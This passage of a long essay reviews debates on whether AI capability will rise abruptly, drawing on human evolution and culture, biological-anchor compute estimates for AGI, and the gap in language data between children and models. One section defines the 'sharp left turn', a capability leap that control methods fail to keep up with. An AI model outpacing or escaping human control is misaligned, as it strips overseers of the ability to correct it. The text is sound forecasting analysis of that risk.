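Christiano thinks the human jump was abrupt because natural selection was favouring other things. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection would have done little to preserve those changes. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, will keep choosing whatever makes their systems more useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

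Boyd and Richerson's model supports the claim about individuals, since imitation brings an individual little benefit until it is common. An AI developer does not face this obstacle, because a great deal of text already exists for the first model that can learn from it.

Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. Evolution and AI development differ, but he denies that this difference makes smooth progress the natural expectation. In a later exchange, they disagreed about what to measure. Christiano said that AI systems gradually get faster and better at particular tasks, and that one could measure how well they advance AI research without human help. Yudkowsky still expected progress to take off suddenly at a high enough level, as it did with humans. He has a point that steady progress on tests can coincide with an abrupt change in the world, because some tasks have little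 effect until a system can complete every step.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He divided it into two questions and gave rough probabilities for each:

- **Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture?** Ngo put this at 50%.
- **Will people continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their AI systems?** He put this at 30%.

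Ngo based the first number on three possible reasons why other species lack advanced cultural skills. He gave 40% to the skills not being very useful to an animal without near-human general and social abilities, 45% to selection not directly favouring them, and 15% to their being too complex for an animal without those abilities to acquire. Only the second reason fits Christiano's reply well. The other two suggest that cultural ability appears quickly once certain other abilities are in place, which might also be true of AI.

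Ngo supports the first reason by citing Lewis and Laland on the large effects of small gains in copying fidelity. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill might cross its own threshold at a different time, with catching a fish doing so before building a house, so the number of skills a group could keep would rise gradually.

Another reader pointed out that Ngo's two probabilities seem to imply an 85% chance that Christiano is wrong. If both answers have to be yes and the questions are independent, the chance that Christiano is right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting an abrupt takeoff. He replied that he was evaluating an objection to an objection to one piece of support for the original claim, and that with each step he became less confident that the discussion was still about the right thing.

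Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the first question missed the point. Simple changes must have existed, he said, because humans evolved. He compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then picks up abstract algebra quickly because a physics problem requires it. The student's knowledge of algebra jumps only because the student had been aiming at physics. Similarly, natural selection did not favour culture until late, whereas people will judge AI by its usefulness throughout its development. Shah would therefore expect AI developers to make continuous progress, even if they were no better than evolution at finding improvements.

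Ngo then clarified that by a simple change he meant one that moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce in about 100,000 years. He also imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano and Shah would expect the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like our ancestors'. Nobody can run this experiment, but Boyd and Richerson's model supports Shah's view, because a breeder could keep the first imitators alive until there was something for them to copy.

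Even if Shah is right about monkeys, Christiano's reply depends on developers' ability to recognise and pursue what would make AI more useful. Ngo doubts they will always manage this. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their criticisms in *Perceptrons*, and neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Delay can also make the eventual jump in capability larger, because an idea that multiplies what a computer can do adds more once computers are a hundred times faster. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to score and find that it acquires a quite different ability.

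### Pope's comparison of brains and genes

The AI researcher Quintin Pope went further than Christiano. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that once we understand why humans advanced so suddenly, we should stop using the episode to forecast AI at all. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's capabilities that methods for controlling it fail to keep up with.

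In most species, Pope says, each generation learns a great deal and then dies, taking that learning with it. Only small changes in the population's genes carry over. Human culture passes on some of what individuals have learned, and individuals learn much faster than genes change. Pope supports this with a rough calculation:

- A brain makes two updates per second, which he considers a conservative figure.
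- A generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates.
- If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, about 126,000 updates' worth survives from each brain.
- Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

The result depends heavily on treating a brain update and a genetic update as equally valuable. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but many brain updates merely repeat what millions of other people have learned, such as how to walk or recognise a face. A generation of selection, by contrast, tests many gene variants across a whole population. If the average brain update were worth a thousandth of a genetic one, culture would be only about 126 times faster. That is still a big lead, and the archaeological and historical record leaves little doubt that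 human culture can advance faster than genes. The calculation helps explain how culture could be so much faster, but it is less helpful in explaining why only humans managed this, since a chimpanzee's brain also makes an enormous number of updates.

Pope therefore concludes that humans advanced suddenly because they found a way around a peculiar waste of learning. He sees no comparable waste in AI development. To reproduce it, developers would have to let a system learn through billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into training a few large models. They discard old models, but each new one uses far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering what they had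 learned would not greatly speed up progress.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems could speed up AI research, or collect new training data that makes them more capable. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the beginning of human culture, and he thinks forecasters should study such mechanisms directly.

Pope's account also leaves a later jump unexplained. Farming societies became far more powerful than neighbouring foragers within a few thousand years, although the foragers already had language and rich cultures and human brains had changed little. If culture can accelerate again long after people learned to pass on knowledge, ending the waste of individual learning cannot be the only source of sudden progress.

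### Kulveit's objections

In a published reply to Pope, Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, disputes the claim that other animals lose everything they learn. In many species, parents teach their young or the young imitate them. Parents also influence their offspring through hormones, symbiotic microbes and changes to the environment, such as a beaver's dam. Such channels have evolved many times. Kulveit finds it suspicious that other species did not evolve to pass on more learning, if doing so would have brought a large and easily gained benefit.

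Most of these channels have little to do with knowledge. A young beaver that inherits a pond, for example, does not also inherit a better way to build one. Kulveit's more serious example is mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. According to Kulveit, about 10% of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, and he thinks they provide a high-capacity channel for imitation.

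Mirror neurons may well contribute to imitation, but they do not show that monkeys could already transmit as much as humans do. Researchers discovered them in macaques, which are poor at imitating new actions. A monkey can have neurons that respond to a familiar grasp and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar technique by watching, and the number of such neurons does not measure how much an animal can learn this way. In a 2022 review, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur found strong evidence that brain areas containing mirror neurons help people copy body movements. They found that these areas contribute to simple tasks such as telling one grip from another, but not to working out what someone intends. They also concluded that mirror neurons acquire their properties largely through learning.

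The rest of Kulveit's objection still holds without them, because chimpanzees do have lasting traditions. Pope answered that these channels of transmission are already full. Suppose each generation of chimpanzees can pass on only 50 useful techniques, however many it learns. Each generation then starts with 50 techniques beyond what its genes supply, but this advantage never grows. Humans could keep adding to what they passed on, so their advantage grew with every generation.

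Kulveit disagreed that the channels were full and thought it more likely that animals stopped transmitting more because the extra benefit did not outweigh the disadvantages. The start-up problem in Boyd and Richerson's model supports both sides, because it explains how animals could miss out on a large benefit but also means that a shortage of capacity was not the whole problem.

Kulveit also objects that nobody knows what set off the human change. It might have been a greater capacity to transmit knowledge, fire, language, trade between specialists, or the point at which ideas began to spread to more than one new person on average. He imagines a world in which ancestral humans already have all the capacity they need but lack a particular 128-bit message. Once somebody stumbles on it, the message greatly increases their fitness and is copied from then on. Such a world would be much more prone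 to sudden jumps than one in which the capacity to transmit knowledge grew slowly.

He argues that the abilities of people today can't be used to identify the original cause of culture, because humans have spent perhaps 10,000 generations adapting to it. Chihuahuas are loyal and harmless, but nobody thinks their wolf ancestors became dogs because they were unusually loyal and harmless. Children's talent for learning from others might likewise be as much a result of culture as its original cause.

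Pope replied that he had never meant to explain why humans in particular made the jump. He argued that many other conditions may have been necessary, but if wasted learning was one of them, its absence from AI development would still make a similar jump unlikely. Kulveit answered that "waste" was becoming so broad a term that its implications for AI were hard to determine. He also thinks current AI training is very inefficient in its own way, since a model could learn something in one conversation with a user and not retain it in the next.

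Pope is persuasive about the differences between evolution and AI training, but his advice to disregard human evolution depends on knowing what caused the jump in human capability. The archaeological and genetic evidence is too uncertain to establish the cause. Given Kulveit's objections, the comparison with evolution is weak evidence that sudden jumps are possible, and it is little help in predicting when to expect one.

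### Whether one project could pull ahead

The economist Robin Hanson had approached the question by looking at how innovations spread. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two men's exchanges, most of them from 2008. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement by AI.) Hanson imagines a company that works in secret on tools for improving its own tools, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asks why anyone should find a similar story about a small team of AI minds more believable.

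The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave a famous public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Boyd and colleagues make a similar point about bows and kayaks.

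Hanson also explains why the first humans gained so much more than later innovators. Chimpanzees could not acquire a useful change in the human brain, because genes do not pass between the two species. Farming and industry spread by imitation and communication as well as by conquest, so the pioneers' advantage was smaller. He expects information about new technologies to keep leaking to competitors.

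This conclusion holds only if AI advances consist of many small improvements that rivals can copy in time. A leading project could get much further ahead if it found one very important insight and kept it secret. Yudkowsky argued that even if AI systems shared every improvement, people could not install a better algorithm in their own brains. Leaks might therefore prevent one AI project from dominating the rest without preventing AI systems as a group from surpassing people.

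### Limits that do not bind AI

In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, individual learning prepared the way for social learning. Some readers have taken this to suggest another way AI could advance abruptly. AI systems might likewise improve for a while by learning separately, then surge ahead once they could learn from each other.

Shah doubts this. He says social learning became necessary in the simulation because brains could not keep growing and individuals did not live long. An AI system does not have to age or die, and he says its costs rise only in proportion to its size. He therefore expects developers to gain more from improving individual learning than from imitating the human route.

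His claim about costs is right if the amount of training text stays the same, because doubling a model's parameters then doubles the computation needed to train it. But developers usually train larger models on more text, and doubling both quadruples the computation. The cost then rises with the square of the model's size, just as the risk of death rises with the square of brain size in the simulation. Developers can raise more money to cover the higher cost, but a hominin with too large a brain had no way to avoid the higher risk of death.

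Shah's argument depends most on whether small brains and short lives made social learning necessary. Some knowledge is slow to acquire for other reasons. A cook who lived for a thousand years and forgot nothing would still have to wait years to learn whether a new way of preparing manioc was safe, and could feed it to only a limited number of people. A hundred cooks who compared results would find out sooner. AI systems face the same delays when a question can only be answered by experiment, though much less so in mathematics, where a single system could make a lot of progress by thinking.

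Shah limited his point to what the simulation implies. He still expects AI systems to need social learning in practice, because that is how they can use everything people have already learned.

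## Compute estimates for AGI once culture is counted

With no AGI to measure, some forecasters in 2020 based their estimates on the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. A model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This standard is based on impact rather than ability, but a model that met it would probably have to be close to AGI.

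Cotra's draft combined six estimates, each anchored on a biological quantity. The lifetime anchor starts from what one human brain computes on the way to adulthood and has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor starts from what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons and has a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She put 65% on three estimates based on the size of the human brain and 10% on one based on the genome. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

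### The lifetime anchor

Cotra assumed that a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft.

Cotra doubted that developers could match the brain's efficiency, so she multiplied the figure by about 1,000. GPT-3, a language model, had already trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of experience, and AlphaStar on about 10,000. Larger models also need more data, so a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about 100 times as much to train. Human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and Cotra thought training a model was more like manufacturing a device than running one. Babies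 may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, which a model would need extra compute to acquire.

Cotra admits that the factor of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary. Her weakest reason for it is the comparison with natural counterparts. In a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that she compared things like dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have suggested much the same penalty for AI 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning.

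The adjustment brought the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸. The last tenfold increase is therefore based on what companies had not achieved by 2020 rather than on evidence about brains.

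### The evolution anchor

The first nervous systems appeared between 600 million and a billion years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were tiny, so she uses nematodes, which are small worms, to represent the average ancestor. If 10²¹ nematodes each perform 10⁴ FLOP per second, together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. Natural selection wastes much of this compute. Animal populations grow as large as their habitats allow, which may be far larger than the search for intelligence required. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Cotra did not lower her estimate to account for this waste, partly to offset any compute she might have missed.

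*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects other people's criticisms of the anchor, many of which concern computation it leaves out. Animals evolved in a complex environment, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating one. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, negligible beside the anchor's 10⁴¹. Simulating every atom would take something like 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out how detailed the environment must be for intelligence to evolve, and made little progress.

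The figure may also leave out luck, since intelligence may have been very unlikely to evolve on Earth. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, estimated that correcting for this might raise the figure by a factor of up to a million. He also gave a reason not to correct for it. If evolving intelligence required several very improbable steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, which would put the last one about 300 million years ago. The abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the past 10 million years, so they probably did not depend on such a step.

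Improbable steps are evenly spaced only on average, however, so overcoming Boyd and Richerson's start-up problem for imitation could have been one that came late. That would not increase the compute needed for AGI, because models can learn from existing human text.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to use energy to set an upper limit on the estimate. They started from the sunlight the Earth has absorbed and assumed that nature turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body does. This gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a best guess of about 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

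The bound is less secure than it sounds. The Earth absorbs roughly 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. A human body uses about 100 joules a second, which works out to about 10¹³ FLOP per joule using Cotra's figure for the brain. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would yield 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, about two million times the bound. The bound presumably also includes large deductions for energy that never reached a nervous system, so it is only as reliable as those deductions. It is also only five times lower than Cotra's estimate, a small difference for an estimate that could be wrong by many factors of ten.

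### The missing cost of culture

A child who learns to count uses some of the 10²⁴ FLOP in the lifetime estimate, but the estimate leaves out the computation used by the people who invented counting. The same is true of nearly everything else a child learns from other people. If the cultural niche account is right, a lifetime of brain activity produces a competent adult only because earlier generations have already worked out most of what that adult knows.

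Language models learn from much of the same culture that children do. A model's training compute includes the computation needed to learn from human text, but not the thinking that went into the text. When we compare a child's learning with a model's training, we therefore leave out the thinking that produced the culture on both sides, and the omissions may cancel.

The compute that went into producing culture can be left out of an AGI estimate only if the text a system learns from contains the parts of culture that matter, which is doubtful for practical skills, and only for abilities that people already have. A system that had to discover new science would have to produce some of the knowledge itself.

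The evolution anchor includes the computation that went into culture, because it counts every brain, including human ones. But human brains account for so little of the total that culture barely changes it. The anchor omits a larger factor, the environment, which drove much of evolution by killing some animals and not others.

### Three illustrations

Rough arithmetic can show how much compute might be missing. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts, because several of the inputs are little better than guesses.

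The simplest method counts all human thinking. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each brain performed 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 10³⁵ FLOP. If Cotra's figure for the brain is about right, this is an upper bound on the computation that produced human culture, because it counts every thought anyone ever had as a contribution. It is still only a millionth of the evolution anchor.

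Another method covers the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds. If 100,000 brains were active at any time and each performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they performed about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP altogether. That would cover both the genetic changes that turned an ape into a human and most of the culture that came with them. The estimate overstates computation by early hominins, whose brains were about the size of a chimpanzee's, and ignores recent population growth. At the same rate per brain, eight billion people would perform as much computation in about 75 years.

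The third illustration counts only the thinking that left something for later generations. Most thinking does not, such as planning meals, recognising friends or working out things that everyone nearby already knows. If only a share *s* of past thinking reached the inherited stock, producing that stock took *s* × 10³⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much this estimate depends on *s*.

| Share of thinking that reached the stock | Cost of producing the stock (FLOP) | Equivalent number of lifetimes |
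|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10³⁵ | 100 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10³³ | 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10³¹ | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10²⁹ | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

Pope used a share of one in 10,000 when he compared the speeds of cultural and genetic change, but nobody has measured the true share. Even if it were one in 100 million, producing the stock of culture would have taken 1,000 times as much computation as raising one child.

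The figure for the brain is also very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, which would put the total for all human lives between 10³² and 7 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the top of that range, human thinking alone would exceed Cotra's evolution anchor. However, changing this figure multiplies the compute for one lifetime and for all lifetimes by the same factor, so the number of lifetimes in the table stays the same. That number depends on how many people have lived and on *s*, which is by far the less certain.

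### Why brain activity is not search effort

Cotra herself gives a good reason not to treat brain activity as a measure of progress. She estimates that training AlphaStar took less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a single second. AlphaStar played StarCraft well, but if equal computation produced equal progress, it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish.

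Natural selection works through which animals survive, so each life provides very little information, however much the animal's brain computed. Pretraining, by contrast, uses a model's errors to adjust billions of parameters at once. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, thought evolution-like methods were so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%.

Cultural accumulation also depends on how many variants people try, so group size matters in Henrich's model. If bow-makers' brains performed twice as many FLOP but the makers produced no more or better bows, the computation behind the bow would double without improving it. The more a tradition owes to copying and lucky accidents, as the cultural niche account proposes, the less useful its makers' brain activity is for estimating the effort needed to produce it.

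The third illustration has a further problem, because failed attempts are part of a search even when nobody copies them. A cook who tried a worse way of preparing manioc added nothing to the inherited stock of knowledge, but someone had to try the bad methods for others to settle on the good one. The computation required therefore lies somewhere between the thinking whose results were passed on and all the thinking people did.

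Some of the work involved no thinking, since the test of each method was its effect on the health of the cook and her family. A computer could avoid waiting years for those effects only by simulating human bodies, which could take far more compute than brains used on the problem.

### Current models and the error in the forecast

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers do not always publish such figures, so larger runs may exist. The table compares this run with the other estimates.

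| Estimate | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Lifetime anchor, Cotra's median | 10²⁸ | 20 times |
| Human line over six million years | 2 × 10³⁴ | 40 million times |
| All human lives | 10³⁵ | 200 million times |
| Evolution anchor, Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 40 trillion times |
| Evolution anchor, Cotra's median | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |

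Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach the lifetime anchor's median within two years of Grok 4 and the total for all human lives about 12 years after Grok 4. The second date is unrealistic, because costs could hardly keep rising that fast for so long.

These comparisons use physical compute, whereas Cotra's estimates assume the methods of 2020. Better methods need less computation for the same performance, and she badly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he attributes her error mainly to this underestimate.

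Alexander compares growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Cotra's forecast implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the figure based on Epoch AI's data is 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Cotra expected better methods to make training 30% more efficient each year, but they made it about 200% more efficient. That underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from physical compute, which grew somewhat faster than she expected.

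Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not yet test their methods on one. But the 2012 program had become easy to match by then, and later research found that methods improve much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

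Alexander reports that a later version of the model predicts AGI in 2030 when it uses the newer growth figures. This is limited evidence for his explanation, because the recalculation also lowered the compute that AGI was assumed to need. His claim that the more extreme anchors hardly affected Cotra's date is better supported. They roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the middle estimate based on the human brain would have given nearly the same answer. Adjusting the lifetime or evolution anchor to allow for culture would therefore have done little to correct her forecast.

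Yudkowsky objected to the whole method, partly because he expected new ideas in AI to make such calculations obsolete. Alexander replies that no shift that large has happened. This is debatable, since AI systems progressed to longer tasks much faster after 2024, when developers trained them to spend more compute working through a problem before answering. A forecast based on training compute alone does not capture that gain.

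If training became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's 2025 training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet Grok 4 did not transform the world. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but not decisively, because Cotra's estimate has a long upper tail.

### Which anchor culture moves

The cultural account raises the lifetime anchor if an AI system has to produce for itself the knowledge that a child inherits. If one thought in 10,000 enters the shared stock of knowledge, the unadjusted estimate rises from 10²⁴ to 10³¹ FLOP, which is 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the system can learn that knowledge from human text, the anchor does not change.

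The evolution anchor hardly changes in either case. Even if culture explained everything that distinguishes people from chimpanzees, and developers could skip the whole human line, they would save only about 2 × 10³⁴ of 10⁴¹ FLOP, or less than one part in a million. They would still need the compute to produce something like an ape.

The optimistic argument therefore still depends on whether developers can build a good learner without repeating animal evolution. Language models give some reason to think they can, because they learn a great deal from text using a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP. But this would be true even if Pinker were right about how humans became so capable.

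## Why children need far less language data than language models

Language models use far less compute than evolution did, but they need far more language than any person will ever hear or read. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate a child's early input at 10⁷ to 10⁸ words and a modern model's training text at 10¹² to 10¹³. The model therefore gets 10,000 to a million times as much language as the child.

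*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child in a home with little talk may hear a tenth as many. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have taken in 400 million words. GPT-3's developers trained it on about 500 billion words and word fragments, over 1,000 times as many. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that person would hear about 1.1 trillion words.

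Inherited culture is one possible explanation for this gap. Adults simplify their speech for children, show them what words refer to, and pass on a language that earlier generations of children managed to learn. If this help doesn't explain the gap, children must either learn better than models or learn from something besides words.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The breadth of what language models learn explains at most part of the gap in data. A large model learns dozens of languages and much of what lawyers, doctors and programmers write, while a child learns the speech of one community. But even if 99.9% of a 10¹³-word training set dealt with things no child learns, the remaining 10¹⁰ words would be 100 to 1,000 times as many as a child hears.

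Learning an additional language may also take less extra text than one would expect. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, researchers trained models on 100 million words in either one language or two. The bilingual models did about as well as the monolingual models in one language and also did well in the other. The training text was synthetic or machine-translated, so real bilingual conversation might be harder to learn from.

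A better comparison is how much text a model needs to learn one particular ability. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, which makes one sentence correct and the other incorrect. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports a best score of 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%.

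The gap is therefore small on common points of grammar. It is larger for learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that models of this size could not do this reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after a model had seen 2.5 to 5 billion fragments of text, roughly 25 to 500 times a child's input. Even a model that has the mechanism may still use it poorly.

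The tests are also unequal. Frank points out that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and give models complex reasoning problems. But BLiMP only requires models to choose between two sentences, while a five-year-old has to produce sentences and mean something by them.

### Innate structure and the genome

Natural selection may have given babies a head start, either as inborn knowledge, which Cotra allowed for, or as brain connections that let them acquire such knowledge quickly. Babies would inherit either one genetically, though humans may share much of this inheritance with apes, which also have to deal with objects and with each other.

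The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that a genome can specify only a small part of a brain, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes therefore have to supply general rules for growing a brain, and experience settles most of the details.

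General rules in the genome can evidently prepare an animal for quite specific behaviour, since foals walk within hours of birth. The genome's 750 megabytes is also far larger than the program that defines a language model's structure, which can fit on a few pages. The genome is too small to hold a copy of an adult's brain, but it could hold strong inborn biases, including biases towards certain kinds of grammar.

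Chomsky argued that children must have such biases, because what they hear fits many grammars, yet they settle on the right one. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the main verb's auxiliary, and not "is", the first auxiliary. Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks trained on about 10 million words of children's conversations failed to follow this kind of rule. In another, GPT-2, a small model that predicts the next word, scored 65% on a wider range of constructions that Chomsky's supporters cite. It did barely better than guessing on questions, and increasing its training text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

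These failures are evidence against the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky. Bazin and colleagues rightly add that the failures do not prove him right either, because the networks, unlike children, also had no eyes, hands or parents.

### Sight and touch

Children often hear a word while looking at the thing it refers to. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a machine could learn from this. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to associate what was in view with what people were saying at the time. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

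A tiny part of one child's experience is therefore enough for a fairly general learner to connect some words with things. But the main test covered only 22 words, all for things that were easy to see. It did not test whether sight helps with learning grammar or reasoning about a new problem.

BabyLM's organisers have tried adding pictures to text. In 2025, their two image-and-text models averaged 54.7 and 55.8 on language tasks, about the same as the 55.4 averaged by GPT-2 trained on text alone. Versions of GPT-BERT, a text-only model that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks, scored between 57.8 and 63.0. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no competitor's image-and-text model has beaten the organisers' own.

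This is weak evidence that sight doesn't help children learn language from less data, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for seeing a kitchen, where a child can also pick up a cup and drop it. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the images they supplied may have held competitors back. Blind children provide better evidence. They learn to speak fluently, though some start late, so sight cannot be essential to learning language from a modest number of words. Touch and hearing might still make up for its absence.

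A child's experience of seeing and handling things is neither genetic nor cultural inheritance, although the senses are genetic and most objects in a home are products of culture.

### Conversation and feedback

The psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues think children learn quickly because they learn actively. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, they emphasise that children explore with their hands and mouths, crawl towards whatever interests them and point at things. An adult can then name the object the child is already focused on, whereas a language model has no way to request information during pretraining.

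In 2025 BabyLM added a category in which a small model could learn from a larger one. In the organisers' version, over 20 rounds, GPT-2 wrote continuations of texts, the larger model corrected them, and GPT-2 trained on the corrections. GPT-2 averaged 54.1 on language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 it scored when trained on text alone, while its score for resembling human readers and learners rose from 17.1 to 20.4. The winning entry, whose larger model graded story endings for coherence, readability and creativity, scored only slightly higher, at 54.4 and 20.8. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in this category outperformed those trained in the ordinary way.

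The experiments may underestimate the value of conversation, because a program that corrects text is not much like a parent who follows a baby's gaze. They could also overestimate it, because the larger model had learned from far more text than any child hears, and its corrections could pass some of that learning on.

The evidence on how much children depend on speech addressed to them is mixed. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of lowland Bolivia, whose children learn their language despite hearing very little such speech. Other studies they cite, mostly of children learning English, found that speech addressed to a child helps considerably, while overheard speech helps little.

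Conversation would count partly as cultural inheritance, since communities differ in how much adults talk to babies and what they say. If Tomasello is right that people evolved to share attention, conversation also depends on genes.

### The words children hear

Speech to young children is simple and repetitive, and it becomes more complex as they grow. It might therefore be unusually good to learn from, and this would count as cultural inheritance. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested the idea by training the same models on five kinds of text, with about 24.5 million words of each. One kind was real conversations with English-speaking children, and another was conversations with children that GPT-4, a much larger model, had made up.

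They used GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanks. The grammar test, Zorro, resembles BLiMP but uses only words that children hear. The meaning score is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are.

| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, meaning | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
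| Made-up conversations with children | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
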